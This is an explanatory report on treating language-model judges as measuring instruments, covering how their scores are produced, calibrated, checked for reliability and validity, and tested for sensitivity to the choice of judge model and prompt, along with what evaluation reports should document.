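# Language models as graders: how to document, calibrate and report them as measuring instruments

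## What does a score given by a language model measure?

A language-model judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades, labels or compares the outputs of an AI system. Researchers also call it an "LLM-as-a-judge", a "grader" or an "autograder". Developers use one when a simple program cannot tell a good output from a bad one, such as a chatbot's advice, a news summary or a medical assistant's counselling of a patient. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes automated evaluations, in which an LLM often does the grading, as "increasingly central" to how organisations measure and compare AI capabilities. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports the same trend and adds that autograders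 "have shown mixed reliability".

We use one invented example throughout. A company collects 1,000 answers from its customer-support assistant and has a language-model judge mark each one pass or fail. The judge passes 600, and the company announces that its assistant is helpful 60% of the time. The 60% is a raw score, the share of answers that one particular judge passed, working from one prompt, with one piece of code reading its replies. Whether that share is a good guide to helpfulness depends on every step between the answer and the percentage.

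### From one answer to a percentage

Suppose a customer writes that a parcel arrived broken, and the assistant replies that she has 30 days to return it and links to the form. The evaluation software pastes both messages into a prompt that describes the judge's task and includes a rubric, the written criteria and score levels to apply. Here, the reply might pass if it states the company's policy correctly and gives the customer a next step. The judge then generates text, typically some reasoning followed by a verdict. Decoding settings control how it generates this text. The best known is temperature, and raising it makes the choice of each word more random. At a temperature above zero, the same reply can pass on one run and fail on the next.

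Code called a parser then turns the judge's text into a label or score. According to UK AISI's documentation, its evaluation software, Inspect, instructs the judge by default to write "GRADE: C" (correct) or "GRADE: I" (incorrect), then extracts the letter by matching a text pattern. Under UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, the scorer marks an answer incorrect if the evaluated system left out a required answer pattern. If the judge's verdict is unreadable, the software leaves the answer unscored and does not ask the judge again. Leaving answers unscored can change the reported pass rate. If 50 of the 1,000 verdicts were unreadable and 570 of the other 950 were passes, the pass rate would be 60% of the readable verdicts but 57% of all the answers.

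Aggregation finishes the job. Inspect's metrics, UK AISI explains, include accuracy (the percentage of scores that are correct) and the mean, for marks on a continuous scale. For the support assistant, where every verdict is readable, let sᵢ be 1 if answer i passes and 0 if it fails:

sᵢ = parse(judge(prompt(rubric, questionᵢ, answerᵢ)))

raw score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀₀₀) / 1,000 = 0.60

Real pipelines are often more elaborate. In the method that Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, built for grading summaries and dialogue, the prompt states the task and one criterion, such as coherence on a scale from 1 to 5. The judge first writes its own list of evaluation steps. The software feeds those steps back together with the article and the summary, and the judge fills in a form with a mark. Liu and colleagues noticed two defects in the marks: one digit, such as 3, tended to dominate,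 and the model gave whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, so that many summaries tied. They therefore weighted each possible mark by the probability that the model assigned to it:

score = p(1) × 1 + p(2) × 2 + … + p(5) × 5

The method used to compute a score from a model's output can by itself change how good a judge the model appears to be. If a model puts probability 0.1 on a mark of 2, 0.6 on 3 and 0.3 on 4, weighting the marks by their probabilities gives 3.2, while taking the most likely mark gives 3. On SummEval, a collection of summaries with human ratings, GPT-4's weighted marks had an average rank correlation of 0.514 with the human ratings, against 0.502 for its unweighted marks. On a different rank statistic, the unweighted marks scored higher, 0.446 to 0.418, which Liu and colleagues attribute to ties among the unweighted marks.

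### Pass marks, ratings and comparisons

The name "LLM-as-a-judge" comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). On MT-bench, a set of 80 open-ended, two-turn questions, GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Older automatic metrics such as ROUGE compare an output's wording with that of a human-written reference, which is little use when many different answers would be good. In the G-Eval experiments, the ROUGE variants had average correlations of about 0.2 or less with human ratings of summaries. Human grading was slow and expensive. A language model could mark thousands of answers cheaply and supply an explanation with each mark, and the practice spread quickly. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) describes judges being used well outside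 model evaluation, to label datasets and to supply the preferences on which developers train new models, and notes that they have begun to be used in the social sciences.

The support company chose the simplest kind of grading, a pass or fail for each answer. It could instead have asked for a mark out of five, or shown the judge two replies to the same customer, one from the current assistant and one from its predecessor, and asked which was better. In an early discussion of these choices, Zheng and colleagues noted that comparing pairs becomes unwieldy as systems multiply, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Ten systems make 45 pairs, and 100 make 4,950. Grading answers singly avoids this problem but may miss fine differences, and they expected absolute marks to shift more than pairwise results when the judge model changes. Some evaluators also have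 a judge rank a whole list at once.

Labels, preferences and numerical scores measure different things, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dear Algo*, a Meta study of a feature that lets people steer their social-media feed in plain words. A 60% pass rate means that 60% of replies met a set standard, whereas a 60% win rate over last year's assistant means only that the new assistant won 60% of comparisons, and both assistants could still be dreadful.

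The prompt for any of these formats can include a reference answer. For the support assistant, the reference might be the relevant paragraph of the refund policy, or a reply that an experienced agent wrote. Zheng and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 on ten mathematics questions, each presented in two orders. With the default prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as right in 14 of the 20 trials. This fell to 6 when the prompt asked it to reason step by step, and to 3 when the prompt included a reference solution. Those counts describe a model from 2023 and are no guide to current ones, but a reference still supplies knowledge that the judge would otherwise need to have, and a mistake in the reference can still pass into the verdicts.

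### The concept behind the number

Helpfulness is what social scientists call a construct, a quality that nobody can observe directly and that a score stands in for. The instrument is everything that produces the score. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) counts annotation guidelines, scoring rules and aggregation procedures as parts of it. The paper builds on a scheme from political science, where scholars have long argued over how to score things like democracy. *Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001) sets out that scheme, which distinguishes four levels between an idea and a number.

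| Level | What it is | In the support example |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | All the meanings that people attach to a word | "Helpful": accurate, polite, quick, solves the problem, promises nothing the company cannot deliver |
| Systematized concept | The explicit definition that one study adopts | A reply is helpful if it states company policy correctly and gives the customer a next step |
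| Indicator | The procedure that scores cases | The judge, with its prompt, rubric, settings and parser |
| Score | The result of applying the procedure | A pass for the broken-parcel reply; 600 passes in 1,000 |

Errors can arise between any two rows, and the remedy depends on where they arise. If a manager objects that curt replies are passing, the dispute is about what "helpful" should mean, because the definition does not mention tone. A better judge would not settle it. If replies that misstate the refund policy are passing, the definition may be fine and the indicator at fault. Wallach and colleagues want evaluators to keep these disputes separate, partly so that people who will never read evaluation code, such as support staff and customers, can argue about the definition.

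Evaluators often skip the second row. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) traced how several papers that reported results for "fluency" had judges grade it on the same SummEval summaries. The original human raters had a short definition, about sentences being well written and grammatical, and marked summaries from 1 to 5 while comparing five side by side. One later paper wrote its own definition and used a scale from 1 to 3. Another kept the original wording, added a stray reference to "disfluency", a term for disrupted speech, and asked for one to five stars or a mark up to 100. A third gave no definition.

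A complete statement of the task also has to name the cases. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) offers a template in which the task is to measure the amount of a concept in instances from a population. For the company, this could be the share of helpful replies in 1,000 replies from all English-language conversations in March. If the company doesn't state the population, readers can't tell whether the 60% also applies to customers who write in Spanish.

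### Reliability, validity, uncertainty

Measurement error is the difference between a score and what it should have been. Random error makes repeated measurements disagree, as when the broken-parcel reply passes on one run and fails on the next. An instrument with little random error is reliable. Systematic error, or bias, shifts scores in the same direction every time, as when a judge favours long replies whatever they contain. Chehbouni and Haddou's paper follows Adcock and Collier in treating bias as a problem of validity, meaning whether scores reflect the concept as defined. A judge that passed every reply containing the word "refund" would be perfectly reliable but almost useless. Methodologists disagree on whether a very noisy score can be valid if it is right on average.

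*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) measures reliability with a coefficient from psychological testing. A value of 0.7 means that 70% of the variation in estimated quality reflects real differences between the items and 30% is measurement error. Running the judge several times and averaging the scores reduces random error but not bias. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes the same point about scientific instruments generally.

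Uncertainty is the range within which the quantity of interest plausibly lies. Evaluators most often calculate the part that comes from sampling. If the 1,000 replies are a random draw from a much larger number, the standard error of the 60% pass rate is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000), or about 1.5 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 57% to 63%. That interval is for the share of all replies that this judge would pass. The share that is truly helpful could lie well outside it, because the calculation leaves out the judge's wrong verdicts, whose rates evaluators have to estimate separately.

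### Calibration

To find out how a judge's scores relate to the truth, we compare them with something more trustworthy. Metrology, the science of measurement, calls this calibration, and this report uses the term as defined by JCGM, the joint committee behind the international vocabulary of metrology. Calibration has two steps. The first relates values from measurement standards to the instrument's readings of them, with the uncertainties of both. The second uses that relation to turn a new reading into a measurement result. For the support assistant, trained staff would label a few hundred of the answers, and the company would compare these reference labels with the judge's verdicts. It would then use that comparison to convert the 60% into an estimate, with its uncertainty, of the share of answers that are truly helpful.

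People who work with judges do not always use "calibration" in that sense. The calibration protocol in *MedConsultBench* (2026), a benchmark for medical consultation systems, comes close. Two board-certified clinicians independently label each case using the judge's rubric, and the protocol then computes how closely the judge and clinicians agree. But an agreement figure alone does not provide the second step, the rule for converting a reading into a result.

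In machine learning, "calibration" usually concerns probabilities. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the statements it gives 90% confidence are true. A judge that replies only "pass" or "fail" states no confidence, but a company can still calibrate it against labels from its staff.

Engineers also say they are calibrating a judge when they rewrite its prompt until its verdicts match human verdicts. A metrologist would call that adjustment, like turning the screw on a bathroom scale until it reads zero. It is often worth doing, and *LLJ Cards* treats it as a separate stage before the final pipeline. But the adjusted judge is a different instrument, so it needs a new comparison with human verdicts.

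### The judge as an instrument

What exactly is the instrument, if editing a prompt replaces it? Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, define a judge configuration as a tuple, an ordered list in which every entry counts. In slightly plainer terms than theirs:

J = (model version, serving provider, prompt, rubric, decoding settings, parser)

Changing any entry produces a new configuration. The model's family or size is not enough to identify a judge, so a report that says only that a well-known model "graded the answers" gives part of one entry out of six. Wang and colleagues at Meta use a similar tuple that adds the rating scale and the threshold, which is the score at which an item starts to count as good. Their offline study used a threshold of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a different threshold could have produced a different count from the same scores.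 The company's 60% likewise depends on both its assistant and its J.

The case for borrowing from metrology predates LLM judges. Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019), in *Metrology for AI*, observed that nobody in other sciences reports a mass or a length without the instrument's precision and its resolution, the smallest change it can detect. AI researchers, by contrast, routinely compared two systems on a dataset without asking whether the dataset could detect the difference between them. The paper was about benchmarks with human labels, but its argument also applies well to LLM judges. A judge has random error, bias and a resolution, which is poor if nearly every summary gets a 3.

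The comparison also fails in other ways. Helpfulness has no unit, and the step from a mark of 3 to a 4 may not be the same size as the step from 4 to 5. There is also no standard to trace the marks back to. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* describes traceability as an unbroken chain of calibrations to recognised standards, with an uncertainty at each stage. A shop's scale has such a chain, which ends in the kilogram. The judge's chain usually has one link, to a group of people with a rubric, who may disagree among themselves. Wallach and colleagues go further, arguing that abstract concepts have no directly observable labels on which everybody agrees, so even a flawless record of human opinion would leave room for dispute about what was being measured.

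Replacing a judge also differs from replacing a thermometer. A new thermometer may read two degrees high, but it will still put a set of objects in the same order from cold to hot. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, model a judge as a function whose zero point, ordering of items and resolution can each change with a new model version. For similar reasons, *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) assigns the physical style of measurement to hardware signals, such as the amount of computation, and suggests that AI behaviour may have more in common with psychometrics, the measurement of mental traits. As with an examiner marking essays, a judge's good results in one subject do not automatically carry over to another. Wallach and colleagues hold that evaluators must re-examine validity whenever they use an instrument in a new context, so a judge that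 the company has checked on refund requests needs another check when the assistant starts to handle insurance claims.

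## How much does a result depend on the judge and prompt chosen?

The argument for documenting a judge has three premises:

1. A score depends on the judge configuration as well as on the answer.
2. Configurations that a competent evaluator could defend give different scores to the same answers.
3. A reader who sees only the score cannot tell which configuration produced it.

If all three hold, nobody can interpret a score that comes without its configuration.

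The same 1,000 answers can get a different pass rate when the judge changes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) treats this as a problem of validity, because a higher score may come from better answers or only from a new judge.

Readers cannot tell from the score alone how often an assistant is helpful, because the score also depends on how strict the judge is. Suppose a strict judge fails a quarter of the helpful replies and all of the unhelpful ones. If 80% of an assistant's replies are helpful, this judge will pass 60% of the total. A lenient judge that passes every helpful reply and a third of the unhelpful ones will also pass 60% when only 40% are helpful.

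The case for reporting the judge and prompt depends on how much results vary between reasonable choices, which has to be measured. If every reasonable choice passed between 59% and 61% of the same replies, leaving out the details would be untidy but harmless.

### Twelve judges mark the same essays

Essay marking is a good place to look because schools have long had to deal with examiners who mark too harshly. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had language models from four providers mark 2,377 student essays. Twelve models marked 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Eleven marked 1,400 English essays from ASAP, a public collection, because one model became unavailable partway through the study. Each model marked each essay three times. Sunkavalli preregistered the hypotheses and the rules of analysis before collecting any marks.

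On ENEM's scale of 0 to 1,000, the most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human marks, and the most severe, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below them. That is a gap of 219 points for the same essays and rubric. Yet the judges looked almost equally good by the usual test, correlation with the human marks, which ranged only from .47 to .56. Correlation measures whether essays with higher human marks also get higher marks from the judge, so it would not change if a judge took another 100 points off every essay.

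A judge's severity matters a great deal when there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays in the collection passed on the human marks but failed on those from Amazon's Nova Lite.

Human examiners also differ, but by much less when they have trained together. In each of the four sets of English essays, the two trained raters' average marks were within about 1% of the scale of each other, while the 11 judges' averages spread over 15% to 33% of it. Eleven raters will naturally span a wider range than two, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations and found the judges' to be 8 to 15 times as large. The human marks for the Portuguese essays are a less reliable basis for comparison, because they came from practice websites that published one score per essay and no information about who gave it. This makes it uncertain how far each judge is from a proper human standard,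 but it does not affect the 219-point difference between the judges.

Adding a fixed number of points to a severe judge's marks will not always correct them. On two of the four English sets, every judge marked weak essays relatively leniently and strong ones severely. One set showed no such pattern, and the fourth mostly showed the opposite.

Sunkavalli next tested whether the order of the judges, from lenient to severe, stayed the same when the rubric was reworded. Kendall's τ measures the agreement between two orderings, from 1 if they are identical, through 0 if they are unrelated, to −1 if one is the reverse of the other. In Portuguese τ was .89, which means that about 3 of the 55 pairs of judges switched order. In English it was only .56, which means that about 12 pairs did, so predictions about which judges would be stricter under a paraphrase of an English rubric would often be wrong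 if they were based on the original. Asking for one overall mark instead of five sub-scores also changed the judges' severity, in the largest case by 0.79 standard deviations of the human marks.

Sunkavalli regards it as unresolved whether the judges show more halo than trained humans. Halo is a rater's tendency to let a general impression influence every sub-score, so that an essay with elegant sentences also gets a high mark for its argument. In the study's preregistered comparison, the judges' average halo was .26 against .15 for the humans, just enough to meet the criterion for excess halo. But the judges' figure came from Portuguese essays and the humans' from English ones. When Sunkavalli had the judges mark the English essays on the same traits as the human raters, the result reversed. The median judge's halo was .19 on one set and .37 on the other, while the four human figures ranged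 from .36 to .59. Those human figures had previously been between 0 and .26 and rose only because the new analysis fitted judges and humans together. A clearer result was that asking for each sub-score in a separate call cut the median halo of six cheap judges from .31 to .16, so it is worth reporting whether a pipeline makes one call or five.

Averaging repeated runs reduced random error but not bias. Nine of the 12 judges reached the conventional standard of .80 for repeatability with a single call, and the other three reached it with two. But even with three calls averaged, the best judge was closer than a second trained human to the first trained human's marks on only one of the four English sets. Setting the temperature to zero removed 38% to 100% of the variation between repeats, depending on the judge, but shifted average severity by at most 9 points in 1,000.

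### Where judges mostly agree

Other tasks give a more comfortable picture. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, combined ten models with three levels of prompt detail and four rating scales, and had all 120 resulting judges rate how positive or how toxic some 500 sentences were. On a scale from 1 to 7, the judges' average ratings differed from those of human raters by just 0.11 points on average. In another task, 60 judge designs checked answers to very hard exam questions, with the correct answer in the prompt, and were right between 92.7% and 98.3% of the time. (Agreement among the judges themselves settled most of the reference labels here, which flatters the accuracy figures.)

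Even so, the design choices had effects that accuracy does not show. Vaugrante and Hagendorff measured leniency as the share of a judge's errors that wrongly accepted an answer. It was 81% with the shortest prompt and 52% with the longest, while accuracy barely changed. Leniency can change the reported pass rate even when accuracy stays the same. Suppose 600 of 1,000 replies are good and two judges each misgrade 35, so both are 96.5% accurate. If one wrongly passes all 35 and the other wrongly fails all 35, they report pass rates of 63.5% and 56.5%.

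The choice of model affected ratings more than the prompt or the scale did in most of these comparisons. The exception was toxicity, where a scale from −3 to 3 pushed ratings up, probably because zero reads as "neutral" rather than as the middle of the range. Changing the scale alone moved one judge's average by 0.93 points.

Judges' results depended more on their design when the task was more subjective. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Across 64 versions of a prompt, models generally changed their labels more often on texts about which human annotators disagreed. Rating helpfulness is probably closer in subjectivity to grading essays than to checking answers against a key, so the support company can expect its scores to depend more on the judge's design than the exam-question results suggest.

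An average score can also stay nearly the same while individual verdicts change. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' fixed answers to 500 Arena-Hard benchmark prompts and judge which was better. Rerunning the judge with the same instructions at temperature zero moved the overall score by about one point out of 100, but the outcome (win, tie or loss) changed on 21.2% of the prompts. Changes in one direction mostly cancelled changes in the other.

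Yorke then varied the instructions in eight combinations. Telling the judge to put accuracy first lowered the overall score by only half a point, though 26.9% of outcomes differed from the default. The new criteria accounted for about 6.7 percentage points of that difference, and the judge's ordinary inconsistency accounted for the rest. Asking for a verdict without any reasoning, which also meant dropping several other instructions, changed 41.6% of outcomes and lowered the score by 4.1 points, mainly because ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. Most of these changes would be acceptable to a company that wants only the average, but not to one that uses individual verdicts to decide which replies a person should review.

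### When only the ranking matters

Many people use judge scores only to find out which system is best, and a judge that takes 100 points off every score leaves the order unchanged. One of Sunkavalli's results seems to support this use. Sunkavalli ranked judges by their agreement with human marks, then corrected for each judge's severity and ranked them again. Sixteen pairs of judges changed places, but the largest change was .029 on the agreement scale, and chance alone could produce changes of up to .107. The preregistered hypothesis that severity overturns rankings therefore failed.

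The result is weaker support than it looks because the test could not have detected a reversal smaller than about .11, and the five leading judges were within .031 of one another. The test also ranked the judges themselves, while most people want to rank the systems that judges grade.

For evaluated systems, Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, works out when the reply holds. The model comes from generalizability theory, a branch of educational testing that splits the variation in marks by source. In simplified form, each mark is a sum:

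mark = overall average + system + item + judge + (system × judge) + (other combinations) + noise

The judge term is severity. If the same judge marks two systems on the same items, it appears in both totals and disappears when we subtract one from the other. The system × judge term does not disappear. It covers anything that makes a particular judge kinder to a particular system, such as a taste for long answers or for the output of related models. Testing more items does not reduce it, so with a single judge the reliability of a comparison has a ceiling:

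ceiling = σ²(system) / (σ²(system) + σ²(system × judge))

Anand estimated the ceiling using nine judges that graded 42 systems on questions from MT-Bench and other benchmarks. On MT-Bench it was 0.60, below the conventional standard of 0.80. At that level, the variance (σ²) from the judges' individual leanings was two-thirds as large as the variance from real differences between systems. The ceiling rose to about 0.80 when Anand kept only the six current-generation judges. It also reached about 0.80 when eight of the nine judges used MT-Bench's own prompt template, scale and reference answers instead of a generic rubric.

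Comparing answers in pairs worked far better, with a ceiling of 0.99 provided that each pair appeared in both orders. So "we only care about the ranking" is a fairly good defence for balanced pairwise comparisons but a risky one for rubric marks.

The result also depends on how close the systems are. Anand calculates that one judge scoring all 80 MT-Bench questions with the generic rubric can reliably detect only differences of about 0.54 points or more on a five-point scale. Anand found 17 papers that claimed an improvement on MT-Bench, and every improvement was smaller than that. In Yorke's experiment, three identical runs ranked the same model 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28, because several other models scored within two points of it.

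*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) compared five judges' rankings of nine systems with human preferences. The judges compared answers in 4,000 contests from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Han and Kim had preregistered the hypothesis that judges would rank the systems much as people did, with a median τ above .8, but the median was .67. Two judges had a τ of .89, which means each ordered 2 of the 36 pairs of systems differently from people. GPT-6 Luna had a τ of .17 and ordered 15 pairs differently. A reader who saw only Luna's ranking would have been badly misled, although with nine systems, random errors could explain any one of these figures.

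Some rankings are fairly stable across judges. *Omni-Persona* (2026), a benchmark for personalised assistants, compared 11 models under alternative judges. Its main ranking changed less than the absolute scores did, though a secondary ranking was more sensitive to the choice of judge.

The ranking defence works when one configuration grades every system on the same items, the gaps between systems are larger than the judge's own biases could produce, and nobody uses the absolute figures. "Our assistant is helpful 60% of the time" is an absolute figure, so the defence does not cover it. "Our new assistant is better than last year's" might qualify if the company grades both with the same judge, instead of reusing last year's scores, and readers know that it did.

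### From labels to research conclusions

Researchers also use language models to label texts and then run statistics on the labels. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) examined how often the choice of model and prompt changes the conclusion. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and several prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They ran each test with human labels and again with each model's labels, and counted an error when the two conclusions differed.

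The error rate for conclusions was about 31% with the best models and about 50% with the smallest, compared with about 62% for conclusions drawn at random. These rates give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. More accurate labelling reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. On one task, labels that scored 96% on a standard accuracy measure still gave a 16% risk of a wrong conclusion. Results close to the threshold of statistical significance were the least reliable.

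By choosing the model and prompt, a researcher could usually get the result they wanted. When there was no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt found a statistically significant one for 94.4% of hypotheses. When there was a real difference, at least one combination failed to detect it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed its direction in 68.3%. Even when the choice was limited to the seven best models, false findings were possible for about 70% of hypotheses. Some combination almost always gave the correct conclusion too, so a reader who sees the result from only one combination cannot tell whether the researcher chose it to get that result.

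Baumann and colleagues also report that prompt design accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in errors. Prompts are still not safe to ignore, because the study's statistical model explained only 15% of the total variation, and its only prompt variables were the level of detail and whether the prompt included examples. Even if prompt design matters little on average, a determined researcher can still have many chances to get a desired result by changing the prompt.

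The models in that study, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are now old, and larger ones made fewer errors, so the 31% is not an estimate for current systems. But the mechanism remains. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) describes persistent disagreement even among frontier models and argues that choosing a model means choosing an "error profile". Suppose the support company wants to know whether business customers get better help than private ones. If business customers tend to get short replies and the judge undervalues short replies, the judge will create a gap between the two groups' scores that a different judge might not.

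### Sensitivity analysis, step by step

The remedy is to try several defensible configurations and report the results of each. Carlson and Burbano recommend using multiple prompts and models to put bounds on an estimate, instead of looking for one best prompt (discussed in Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026, *LLM-as-evaluator in Strategy Research*). Such a sensitivity analysis has four steps.

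**Evaluators should list the configurations before seeing any results.** They should include only configurations they would have been willing to use alone. The prompts also have to measure the same thing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires prompt variants to keep the same rubric, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method, so that only the wording differs. A version of the support rubric that drops the requirement for a next step defines helpfulness differently, so its results belong in a separate comparison.

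The outcome depends on which judges are on the list. Anand's ceiling of 0.60 came from a panel that included an outdated judge and a deliberately weak one, which few people would choose. An evaluator could also make a result look solid by listing three near-identical judges. Baumann and colleagues therefore advise researchers to preregister their configurations and report results for all of them.

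**Every configuration should be run on the same subsample.** The support company might draw 200 customer questions at random and collect replies from its current assistant and last year's. Three judge models and two prompt wordings make six configurations, and the company runs each one twice on every reply, for a total of 4,800 calls. Sunkavalli's 110,571 calls cost about $460, and at that rate 4,800 would cost about $20.

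Running the same configuration twice shows how much the verdicts change when nothing else does. Yorke recommends repeating every configuration, because the share of outcomes that changed on a rerun ranged from 2% to 21% across the eight sets of instructions. The judge must also generate a new reply each time. Anand found that 99.8% of repeated calls had at first returned the earlier reply, because the software relaying the requests had saved it. If this had gone unnoticed, the judges would have looked perfectly consistent.

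**Report the range, and the share of configurations that keep the conclusion.** Suppose that the company gets these invented pass rates, averaged over the two runs:

| Judge and wording | Current assistant | Last year's | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A, original | 60% | 54% | +6 |
| Judge A, paraphrase | 58% | 53% | +5 |
| Judge B, original | 51% | 46% | +5 |
| Judge B, paraphrase | 47% | 43% | +4 |
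| Judge C, original | 68% | 66% | +2 |
| Judge C, paraphrase | 70% | 71% | −1 |

The current assistant's pass rate ranges from 47% to 70% across the six configurations. If the company's target is 55%, the assistant meets it in four of them. Five show an improvement on last year, by up to 6 points, but the improvement almost disappears with judge C. The company should publish all of these results beside its 60% figure, and also count any configuration that failed to produce usable labels. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026), which applies the same approach to social science, reports that several models returned no usable label even after retries, and that published studies rarely mention such failures.

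Somebody chose the six configurations rather than drawing them at random, so "five out of six" can't be read as an 83% probability. Each pass rate also has a sampling error of about 3.5 points, because it comes from only 200 replies. Judges can also agree and be wrong. In Han and Kim's study, the two judges closest to human opinion reached the same conclusion about 23 pairs of systems, and their only wrong conclusion was one they shared. Requiring two judges to agree filtered out many of Luna's errors, but it left a conclusion for only 35% of the pairs.

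To find out why its results vary, the company can split the variance by source. Judges A, B and C average 59%, 49% and 69% for the current assistant. These averages have a variance of 100, or a standard deviation of 10 points. The two prompt wordings average 59.7% and 58.3%, so wording matters much less here than the choice of judge.

To include the replies and the repeated runs, we can count each pass as 100 and each fail as 0, and estimate how much each source adds to the variance of a single verdict. An average over many replies shrinks some of these amounts and leaves others as they are. The figures below are again invented, and apply to a pass rate from 1,000 replies with one judge, one wording and one run:

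| Source of variation | Variance of one verdict | Divided by | Variance of the pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some replies are better than others | 1,400 | 1,000 | 1.4 |
| Judges differ in severity | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Wording of the prompt | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Judges disagree about particular replies | 600 | 1,000 | 0.6 |
| The same judge changes its verdict on a rerun | 300 | 1,000 | 0.3 |
| Total | 2,405 | | 107.3 |

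The variance of the pass rate is 107.3, so its standard error is about 10.4 points. Without the rows for severity and wording, the variance would be 2.3 and the standard error 1.5 points, which is what the company would get from the usual formula. Severity makes up only 4% of the variance of a single verdict but 93% of the variance of the pass rate. Grading 10,000 replies or running the judge ten times would hardly reduce the standard error, but averaging three judges would bring it down to about 6 points.

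Sunkavalli's data have the same structure. Differences between essays and essay topics made up about 60% of the variance in the Portuguese marks, differences in judges' severity 17%, judges' disagreements about particular essays 14%, and variation in a judge's repeated marks for the same essay 8%. The differences in severity had a standard deviation of 64 points, which marking more essays would not reduce. Variation between repeated marks can account for a larger share in other settings. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small judges scored answers to 29 questions 50 times each, and 45% of the variance came from a judge giving different scores to the same answer.

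An evaluator can estimate such components with a mixed model, a kind of regression that treats questions, judges or prompts as samples from a larger group. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends this method for AI benchmarks and applies it to 22 language models on three benchmarks. It also separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on one fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all questions of that kind. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because a different set of questions could have given a different result.

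NIST's *New Report* on this work gives an example in which the split shows a difference that overall accuracy doesn't reflect. The models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on spotting invalid arguments. On the word problems, they answered the same question more consistently across repeated attempts, but their results varied more from one question to another.

Unlike the three NIST benchmarks, which have answer keys, an evaluation that uses a language-model judge needs extra terms for the judge and the prompt. It also involves the same choice of target. The company can report the share of replies that judge A would pass, with an error of 1.5 points, or the share that a reasonable judge would pass, with an error of 10 points. Readers who see "helpful 60% of the time" will usually assume it means something like the second.

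Once an evaluator has estimated the components, they can be used to choose the most precise design for a given number of calls. For MT-Bench questions and 120 calls per system, Anand calculates that this design uses 30 questions, four judges and one run. With 1,080 calls, it uses 108 questions, ten judges and one run.

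## What should a report say about the judge, the prompt and the scoring?

A provenance record is the published account of how a judge's score was produced. It includes the judge configuration, how the evaluator chose it, and how the judge is related to the evaluated system. With a good record, an outsider could repeat the support company's evaluation, or at least understand why a second attempt gave 54% instead of 60%.

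### Which model did the grading?

Developers can update a hosted model without changing its name, so the evaluator should record the exact version and the dates of use. Camuffo and colleagues cite research that found hosted models' behaviour changed materially over a few months. If the company reports only the model's name, and somebody later gets 54% when grading the same saved replies, nobody can tell whether the company made a mistake or the judge changed. The dates also help because developers withdraw old models. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 1.5 as a judge in their main experiments but had to use Gemini 2.0 in a later one because the older model was no longer available.

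The serving provider matters most for open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. Several companies may offer the same model on different hardware, and some quantise it (store each weight less precisely to save memory). Camuffo and colleagues cite an audit in which accuracy and answer length varied considerably with numerical precision and hardware. A small rounding difference early in a text can change everything the model writes after it.

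Quantising the judge sometimes has a negligible effect. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured how much judges favour answers from their own model family, and found a preference of 6.7 percentage points with heavily quantised judges and 6.6 points at 16-bit precision. Because the paper reports both figures, readers can rule out quantisation as the explanation for the preference.

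Evaluators should also report how they know which model did the grading. If the model is hosted, they can record only the name they requested and the name the service returned, and neither proves which weights produced the grades. Evaluators who use an open-weight model can run their own copy and publish the file's hash, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. Other people can then check that they are using the same judge, though an open model isn't necessarily a better grader.

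### From the prompt to the percentage

A report should include the full prompt and rubric, because "we asked the judge to rate helpfulness" leaves out what counted as helpful. It also helps to include who wrote them. If the developers of the model being graded wrote the rubric after reading its replies, they may have rewarded what it already did well, even unintentionally.

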